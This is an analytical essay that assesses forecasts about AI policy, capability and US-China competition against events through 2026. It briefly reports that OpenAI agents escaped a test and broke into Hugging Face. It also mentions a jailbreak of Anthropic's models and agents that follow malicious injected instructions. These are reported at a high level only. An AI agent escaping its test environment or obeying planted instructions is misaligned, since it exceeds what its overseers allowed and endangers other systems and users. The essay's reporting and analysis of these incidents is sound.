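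But this resistance did not block all regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban from a budget bill. In September 2025 Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed a narrower California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to pay for independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

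The federal government also changed direction in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for public release. Trump endorsed an AI "kill switch" that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House then asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a request that Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discusses.

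On June 12 Anthropic shut off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the administration put export controls on them that lasted until July 1. Techdirt's *Claude stories* reports that someone had found a jailbreak and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government. Its writer, Mike Masnick, points out that investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models now cheered Trump for doing it. A June executive order also set up a voluntary system that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

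The critics had described national security as the companies' best argument against regulation, and they did not foresee that in 2026 it would become the government's reason for controlling what companies released. Washington had used export controls to keep chips from China, and now used them to take an American company's products off the market within days of their launch. The critics had wanted a different kind of regulation. The AI Now Institute had asked for antitrust enforcement, privacy law and public accountability, but in November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing system.

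The Responsible Statecraft contributor had expected resistance to grow as more companies decided they would gain from minimal regulation. Some of the largest developers instead supported more oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body to police AI companies. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. His call suggests that Congress had not yet passed such laws.

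Sceptics doubted the companies' sincerity. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, said Amodei's push for regulation had "the foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market", quoted in Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Boyan Milanov, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, said in September that AI companies asking for regulation were trying to set their own standards. This criticism fits Hassabis's proposal better than Amodei's. One analyst told a trade publication that "self-regulation is not viable", according to a July article in Fortune (2026), and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that Hassabis's scheme would be voluntary at first. By contrast, an August commentary in Fortune (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, for putting oversight outside the industry's control.

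The Illinois audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would cost Anthropic money but not a small startup. A law requiring every developer to buy an expensive audit would give more reason to suspect the companies of wanting to shut out competitors.

The AI Now Institute's 2023 forecast was about structural regulation, or rules that break companies up or limit what they may own. By June 2025 the Justice Department had proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, and was asking courts to make Google sell its Chrome browser and break up its advertising business. Brennan and colleagues reported that Google would argue a break-up threatened national security.

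In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome, mainly because Google had not used Chrome to impose its illegal restraints and because AI products were bringing new competition. Two months later another judge ruled for Meta in a case that could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The ruling was based partly on Meta's competition with TikTok, an app of Chinese origin. Both companies avoided a break-up, as the institute expected, but not because the judges thought America needed them against China. A court-ordered break-up of Google's advertising business would count against the forecast.

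### Public money and military contracts

Brennan and colleagues expected government support for AI companies, which had begun under Biden, to grow quickly under Trump, though they admitted that his policies "remain to be seen".

Six weeks later the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In August 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The following spring Google signed another deal with the Pentagon, and Transformer says this surprised and enraged some Google employees. The Intercept published an investigation of the companies' military contracts that September. The Action Plan also promised faster permits for data centres, which may be worth more to the largest companies than any of the contracts.

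All of these figures are ceilings, and the Army's agreement combined 75 existing Palantir contracts, so much of the $10 billion was not new business. The Pentagon also asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. That request is not comparable with the $1.8 billion it had requested for AI in 2024, because most of the 2026 money was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

The contracts are also small compared with the companies' other income. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $200 million contract would be about 1.2 percent of that, even if the Pentagon spent all of it. The critics correctly forecast more contracts, but the largest developers do not depend on military money to stay in business. The critics' account fits Palantir much better than it fits these developers.

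### Too strategic to fail

The AI Now Institute's 2025 remark that the race made AI firms look "too strategically important, to fail" described how people talked about the companies at the time. It would be a forecast if it meant that Washington would rescue a leading developer from collapse, but that can't be tested because no leading developer has collapsed.

In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had already been due to receive in grants. This is some indirect evidence that Washington will help a company it considers strategic. But in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for data centres, David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI, reasoning that the country had at least five leading developers and that others would replace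 any that failed. OpenAI then said it did not want guarantees. Sacks's reasoning is harder to apply to Nvidia, which has few substitutes. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026 and Trump claimed credit, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute warned that economic and national security now depended on one company and one man.

Critics who thought strategic importance would put companies beyond the government's reach were wrong. A state that depends on a company has reason to control it as well as to keep it alive. Officials withdrew Anthropic's two best models because they considered the models important. The White House's earlier request about Mythos had a similar motive. According to Transformer, officials worried about hackers and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at the same time.

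Brennan and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that the Trump administration would probably expect companies to act in ways "that align more closely with state interest", but they expected that to mean less work on targeted advertising and more on weapons. The June order bears out their general forecast, though the intervention was brief. Anthropic had its models back on the market in less than three weeks.

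### Whether AI was oversold

The AI Now Institute's forecasts about the technology did worse. In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues called AI a bubble and wrote, "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon." Anthropic, which they said had burned through $5.6 billion, made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. It then lost $567 million in the third quarter, mostly because of expensive short-term computing contracts, according to its securities filing. Profitable uses were therefore closer than Brennan and colleagues thought, although it is unclear whether the industry will earn back everything it is spending. They didn't say when the bubble would burst, so that forecast can't be tested. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but a crash years after the warning would be weak evidence of foresight.

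The institute also took a strong position on what AI could ever do. In its chapter on artificial general intelligence, it cited scholars such as Emily Bender and Henry Farrell and explained their view by saying that AI "cannot, in fact, create" and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. This claim about the nature of the technology isn't tied to a particular year, but "cannot" covers the future, so a single clear counterexample would refute it.

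AI models contributed to several new mathematical results in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported. By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. In October an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that solves a standard logic problem faster than a widely used hypothesis had allowed.

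Most human proofs recombine known ideas, so these proofs could still count as creative if they do the same. If "create" is defined so strictly that even solving an 80-year-old problem doesn't count, the claim may be true, but it wouldn't help a government judge what AI can do.

This does not prove the companies' grander claims. The institute reported in 2025 that 76 percent of the AI researchers in one survey thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Nobody can tell yet whether they were right, partly because, as the institute complained, people don't agree on what the term means. Models are also still poor at some kinds of research. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed. The better model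 achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

### Khlaaf on Claude Mythos

Heidy Khlaaf commented often on Mythos after Anthropic announced it, and the AI Now Institute keeps a dated list of her remarks. On April 12 she called the announcement strategic and said the limited release kept independent experts from evaluating the company's claims. She also objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given its false-positive rate (how often it reports flaws that aren't there). On April 29 she told the BBC that there were "a lot of cracks in this narrative that Mythos is all powerful". In June The Guardian quoted her as calling the announcement "a marketing post".

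These are mostly criticisms of Anthropic's evidence, and Khlaaf did not predict how the model would perform. Her request for false-positive rates was sensible, because a tool that reports a hundred flaws is of little use if ninety of them are not real. But independent experts did test Mythos. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak's *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe's Governance Gap*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. However, the model struggled against a hardened and actively defended network.

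A June review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found evidence for both sides. The model's ability to exploit security flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but there was no clear practical gain in its ability to find them.

The charge that Anthropic's warnings are marketing also has some support. Two months after saying that Mythos was too dangerous to release, Anthropic sold the public Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for people who see the company's warnings as scaremongering, but also describes Fable as very impressive. The jailbreak that led to the June order suggests that Anthropic had reason to worry about releasing the model, and perhaps should have worried more.

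Later tests weakened the sceptical position. On December 1 the AI Security Institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, one of them at a median cost of $168. In April the best model had only just beaten a smaller, weakly defended network. The institute had switched off the newer models' safeguards, their target network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start, so the test doesn't show that they could defeat an alert security team.

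Khlaaf's argument about reliability holds up better. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, she said the task had "poor parameters" and that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the attack. She may well be right, but many companies lack good security, and a model that can break into their systems is still dangerous. In their July paper for the AI Now Institute on tricking AI agents, she and Milanov argue that developers can't fix this vulnerability in the model itself, because current models can't reliably tell instructions from untrusted data. A model that reliably told them apart would refute the forecast, but five months is too short to judge it.

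A model can be both unreliable and dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt to break into a network succeeds only 10 percent of the time (an invented figure), and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Khlaaf's doubts are a strong argument against giving AI to the military for tasks where errors kill people, since an air force or a hospital could not use a tool that failed nine times out of ten. They are a much weaker argument against fearing what hackers could do with AI, because a hacker could still use such a tool.

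### What this means for the doubt about theft

In its chapter on artificial general intelligence, the AI Now Institute says that warnings of catastrophe present flawed systems as all-powerful and so encourage the idea that the United States "must prevent China from getting access to these purportedly dangerous tools". If the tools are not very dangerous, Chinese copying is mainly a commercial problem for a few rich companies, and Washington has little reason to restrict trade or research to prevent it.

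Khlaaf makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. According to the AI Now Institute, she says that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a model that has never seen nuclear secrets can't reveal them. By the same logic, someone who steals the model gets no nuclear secrets. This argument is persuasive for secrets, which a model can't easily work out for itself, but much less so for hacking. The models in the December test did original security research, and no one had deliberately planted a way into the network for them to find.

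If the models are as powerful as the 2026 results show, theft would do more harm, so precautions are worthwhile even if theft is less likely. In the earlier invented example of a restriction that costs $1 billion, if the damage from a theft rose from $5 billion to $20 billion, the probability of theft needed to justify the restriction would fall from 20 percent to 5 percent. A person could therefore think officials exaggerate the chance of theft and still support the restriction.

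As models become more powerful, states also have more reason to want them. Researchers writing in Just Security say that governments have "powerful incentives" to develop AI that can carry out whole hacking campaigns by itself. They cite Chinese hackers who used Anthropic's coding agent to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation in 2025. The hackers used the company's own service rather than a stolen model, so protecting the weights would not have stopped them. Limiting a model's release doesn't always keep outsiders from using it either. Zvi, in *AI #165*, notes that unauthorised users from an online forum gained access to Mythos, although being able to use a model is much less than having a copy of it.

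None of this shows that China has stolen a leading model's weights, or how much Chinese developers gained from distillation. The 2026 results don't undermine Sokhansanj's doubts on that point or the objections to creating a new property right in models' answers, because neither depended on AI being weak.

The results affect critics differently depending on why they opposed the race. Those who thought AI was mostly hype have lost much of their argument for treating theft as unimportant. Others, like the Responsible Statecraft contributor, opposed the race because AI might be dangerous. Stronger models make their argument more urgent, but also make it harder to be relaxed about who gets a copy.

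## How the critics' forecasts about China turned out

The critics also made claims about how advanced China's AI is, what its government wants, how it would react to export controls and whether it would cooperate. Most of these claims had no number or deadline, which makes them harder to rate than the forecasts about American policy. For example, the claim that "China is behind" can be true of chips but false of models.

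### Chinese models

González argued in his April 2024 Costs of War paper that Americans overestimated China's AI. If he was right, later evidence should have shown that Chinese developers were further behind than most people thought.

Nine months later, DeepSeek's R1 showed the opposite. Americans had once assumed their best models were more than a year ahead, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy*. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* says that people around the world, and probably many officials in Beijing too, had believed the gap was wider than DeepSeek proved it to be.

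Moonshot's Kimi K3 is further evidence against González, because it rivalled Fable 5 on important benchmarks about six weeks after that model went on general sale. But six weeks understates the lag, because Anthropic had announced Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, more than three months before K3, and K3 was also weaker at hacking.

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from two months to nine. *America's AI Strategy* gives two to three months. In June The Cipher Brief reported assessments of three to six months, a gap that DeepSeek acknowledged when it released its V4 model. The Cipher Brief also reported an Epoch AI estimate of about seven months. A speaker in the Stanford FSI discussion said six to nine. These estimates depend on which abilities people compare, and they cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies produced some of this year's mathematical results with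 internal models, so their lead is probably longer than the estimates suggest.

The lead may also be growing. In late November, Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, put it at nine months, up from a range of three to six. He links this to new American limits on chips, rented computing power and distillation. But the US government had announced its latest chip rules only two weeks earlier, after Chinese companies had trained their current models, so his figure is more useful as a forecast than as evidence that the rules have worked.

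Even nine months is less than the lead that Americans once assumed. As a claim about models, González's forecast was wrong.

### Chinese computing power

The forecast does much better as a claim about computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimated how much heat it could remove, which let them work out how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips filled the buildings.

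Horinger's estimated computing capacity was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times that capacity, and even the top of Horinger's range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye reviewed other large Chinese sites in depth and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

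Huawei's sales suggest that its chips do not give China a large total of computing power, even if they are spread across many medium-sized data centres. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, well below the roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2. Huawei had also sold 600,000 of the older 910B. Even if these were as powerful as the 910C, all of the chips together would only about equal that one American site.

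Somala and Bye (2026) find in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia also produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, based on the number of chips each company makes and the performance of each chip.

### Why models and chips give different answers

Besides using Chinese chips, Chinese developers rent computing power in foreign data centres, equivalent to about a million H100 chips this year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story. That is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. The story forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but the Commerce Department's November rules restrict this kind of rental and may prevent that growth.

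A large gap in chips can also produce a fairly short delay in models, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power. If the computing power needed falls tenfold each year (an invented rate), a developer with *r* times less of it than the leader can reach the leader's present level after log₁₀ *r* years.

| How many times less computing power | Delay in reaching the same level |
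|---|---|
| 4 | 7 months |
| 14 | 14 months |
| 25 | 17 months |
| 100 | 24 months |

At this rate, a Chinese developer that trains its best model with about a quarter of the leader's computing power would be seven months behind. A developer could use that much even if China as a whole has far less than a quarter, because a company can concentrate its chips on one model. The delay would be shorter if the developer were also adding chips, or if it copied some of the leader's work through distillation.

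Companies need chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train models. A developer that publishes its weights needs fewer chips to serve customers, because users run the model on their own machines. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say that Beijing supports open weights partly to offset China's shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders think puts the country about two years behind.

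The difference between the two measures matters for Vagle's claim that slowing American development would not let China win. If Chinese developers are only seven months behind, they could overtake American ones during a one-year American pause by keeping up their present pace. They might slow down, however, because they have fewer chips and would have no new American models to distil. Nobody has tried such a pause, so Vagle's forecast cannot yet be tested.

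### What Beijing wants

Some critics say that China wants to use AI throughout its economy and is not racing to build superintelligence. China's published plans mostly support this view. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 does not mention AGI. Its target for adoption of AI agents and smart devices is more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), the Communist Party also called for carrying out AI+ in full.

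Independent analysts describe similar priorities. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that in several key respects the two countries are "running very different races", and that China is promoting efficient models that people can download cheaply or for free. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the Chinese approach both to Beijing's policy and to constraints on the industry. If the chip shortage explains much of this approach, China's aims could change once it has more chips.

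Chinese companies' goals can also differ from the government's plan. DeepSeek has said since it began in 2023 that it is pursuing AGI, so Food & Water Watch was wrong to suggest that Chinese developers in general have left that goal to the Americans.

Wide use of AI could also give China a large advantage. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that factories using AI generate data that developers can use to improve it. China has designated data as a factor of production and lets companies list it as an asset on their balance sheets. The commission warns that the United States could keep a narrow lead in models and still lose most of the world's users, along with its influence over technical standards. Someone could therefore accept the critics' description of China's aims and still see those aims as a threat.

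In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. These plans are harder to reconcile with the critics' account, because a government that cared only about wide use of AI would have less reason to consider them.

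By August Beijing seemed to be moving towards a tiered system, according to Cheung and Wang. Companies would be free to release basic models, the most advanced would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. But officials had let Moonshot publish K3's weights, and the heads of Chinese labs said the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The lab heads may not have known what officials were planning.

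None of this shows that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Washington also restricted the best American models in 2026, because it feared what hackers could do with them. American actions seem to have influenced Beijing too. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that Chinese officials first treated Anthropic's Mythos as hype or a pretext for shutting China out. She says they later worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

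This resembles the security dilemma that the critics usually describe, except that, by Lee's account, an American model's abilities alarmed Beijing more than any American talk of a race. More careful language in Washington would not have removed that fear.

The evidence partly supports the critics' claim about China's aims. Searching official statements for the word "superintelligence" will become a less reliable way to test that claim, because in September both governments agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence."

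### Military use of Chinese models

Even if a government plans AI for civilian use, its armed forces can use the same models. Chinese strategists hope AI will combine data from many sources and find weak points in an enemy's systems, according to CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI*. They are also exploring its use in missile guidance, target detection and electronic warfare.

Chinese military writers are less confident about carrying out these plans. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who studied dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, told the Lawfare podcast that the writers worry about being behind the United States and think the gap may be widening. They doubt that China can develop every part of an AI system for finding and attacking targets. In the longer term, they hope to use AI to leapfrog the American military.

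This supports critics who say that Americans exaggerate China's present military strength. It is better evidence than a Chinese official's speech, because specialists writing for colleagues have less reason to reassure foreigners. But Chinese experts, like American ones, may have a reason to exaggerate a rival's strength, since an alarming gap helps justify their research budgets.

Hacking needs far less equipment than a new weapons system. *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report on seven Chinese developers, found that their systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Red Lines* argues that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are. This is right for hacking, because a model that trails by nine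 months can still break into a poorly defended company.

*Red Lines* also reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. An agent that obeys an attacker mostly endangers the person using it, so this is a good reason not to install a DeepSeek-based agent but weak evidence about what the Chinese armed forces can do.

### Whether export controls spurred self-reliance

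Critics of export controls warned that denying China American chips would push it to build its own, and China has tried to do so. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train some. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for new chips.

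The best evidence for the critics is that China bought few American chips even when Washington allowed it to. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which is far better than anything Huawei makes in quantity. According to Lee, Beijing had earlier slowed purchases because officials disagreed about whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on the United States. Chinese companies wanted them, but security officials would accept them only as a stopgap. In November Bessent said there was still "a paucity of orders" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

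It is harder to show that the controls caused this. China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom and would probably have continued without American restrictions. But the controls gave officials who wanted self-reliance a much stronger argument and gave companies such as Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

On the other hand, the controls have kept Chinese production low. Somala and Bye say the controls limit Huawei's most important means of expanding, including its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together imply about 99 times as much computing power. The same calculation gives roughly 200 times for 2026, so the gap would narrow but stay very large. The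 figure of 25 times comes from counting chips instead of memory, so it isn't directly comparable. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that run on Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

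The controls therefore seem to have increased China's effort to make chips and reduced the computing power it has now. Critics who predicted the increased effort were largely right. If they meant that the controls would fail, they have been wrong so far, although Chinese models have still closed much of the gap. The commission's *Two Loops* adds that the controls do little about the data that Chinese factories produce as they use AI.

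Beijing's refusal to buy also affects the case for the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The arithmetic may well be right, but China did not order nearly that many. Looser American rules helped Chinese developers less than Nvidia or its opponents might have expected.

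### What Trump and Xi agreed

Critics have said both that the United States and China could cooperate on AI and that describing AI as a race would prevent cooperation. Jake Werner's 2024 article, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, states the optimistic view in its title. The 2026 meetings between President Trump and President Xi Jinping test both claims.

| Meeting | What they agreed on AI | What they left open |
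|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue between the two governments | Whether it would produce a safety protocol |
| Washington, September | Regular talks, and a channel for reporting serious incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Which decisions, and how to check |

The May agreement to start a dialogue appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University. Lee thinks Anthropic's limited release of Mythos helped bring about the agreement by turning general talk about AI risk into a discussion of hacking. If she is right, the release of a frightening American model did more to start the dialogue than any change in how Americans talked about China.

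In September the White House announced the regular talks and the incident channel. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but neither government had explained which incidents it covered (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two months later they still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

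Washington also limited the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

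Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement inconsistently. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second.

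Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers more, but neither side has described a way to verify it. Verification would be hard because an inspector can't tell from the outside whether a person or software approved a strike.

Xi called for more coordination on security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. These statements don't establish that China is the more cautious country. Xi's words are weak evidence of his intentions, because the side that is behind gains more from rules that slow everyone down.

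The critics were right that cooperation was possible. The United States and China distrusted each other but agreed to talk regularly, warn each other about accidents and keep humans involved in military decisions. These are the kind of small steps Jervis recommends.

The critics were wrong if they meant that the race framing would prevent any agreement. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, yet his administration made these agreements. It tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the two presidents still met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who say the new rules will test the truce.

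A weaker version of the claim, that the race limited how far Trump would go, is more plausible. He gave American leadership as his reason for resisting guardrails, and none of the agreements restricts what either country may build. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, so this judgement may soon be out of date.

### Forecasts by those who warned of China

The people who warned about China have a mixed record too. Eric Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would catch up by 2020 was wrong. Chinese models had narrowed the gap by 2026 but still trailed American ones. His forecast that China would dominate the AI industries by 2030 cannot be judged yet. The popularity of China's open-weight models makes it more plausible than it looked in 2020, but the country's shortage of chips makes it less plausible.

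Schmidt's commission was more careful in 2021. It said China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States as the leader in AI within ten years if current trends did not change. Nobody can judge that forecast until 2031, and it may never be possible to judge it fairly, because Washington tightened export controls in 2022, much as the commissioners had asked. If China fails to overtake the United States, the commissioners can say their advice worked, and critics can say the commission exaggerated the danger.

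Later warnings are often vaguer. In April 2025 an article from CNAS (2025) said that a "techno-authoritarian future" was far more likely unless the United States made substantial changes. It gave no date or measure for such a future, so it fails the same test as the critics' vaguest claims. In October 2025 an article from FDD (2025) said that China was already "winning" in the platforms that define the AI era. Its examples were ByteDance in social media and SHEIN and Temu in online shopping. These companies' success is weak evidence about who leads in the most powerful models. The claim was also about the present, so the table leaves it out.

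Schmidt expected Chinese models to catch up much sooner than they did. González made the opposite mistake and thought Americans were overestimating China, shortly before DeepSeek surprised them. Support for Pentagon funding and opposition to military spending were both a poor basis for predicting how quickly Chinese engineers would improve.

| Who | Date | Forecast or claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
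|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critics** | | | | |
| González | April 2024 | Americans overestimate China's AI | Models came within months of the American leaders, but computing power stayed far behind | Partly borne out |
| Transformer, Food & Water Watch | 2026 | China is not racing to superintelligence | Plans stress wide use, but some companies pursue AGI and Beijing may restrict its best models | Partly borne out |
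| Critics of export controls | After 2022 | Controls will spur Chinese self-reliance | China builds more chips and buys few H200s, but Huawei produces about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia | Partly borne out |
| Werner | 2024 | An arms race is not inevitable, so cooperation is possible | Regular talks, an incident channel and a pledge on military AI, with no limits on development | Borne out for limited cooperation |
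| Critics of the race framing | Various | The framing will prevent cooperation | Trump made agreements while still trying to win the race | Wrong in its strong form |
| Vagle | October 2026 | Slowing American AI will not let China win | No slowdown has happened | Untestable so far |
| **Those who warned of China** | | | | |
| Schmidt | 2017 | China will catch up by 2020 | Chinese models still trailed in 2026 | Wrong |
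| Schmidt | 2017 | China will dominate the AI industries by 2030 | Strong in open-weight models, weak in chips | Untestable so far |
| Schmidt's commission | 2021 | China could take the lead within ten years if trends do not change | The gap in models narrowed, and American policy changed | Untestable so far |
| CNAS | April 2025 | Without major changes, a techno-authoritarian future is far more likely | No date or measure to check | Untestable |
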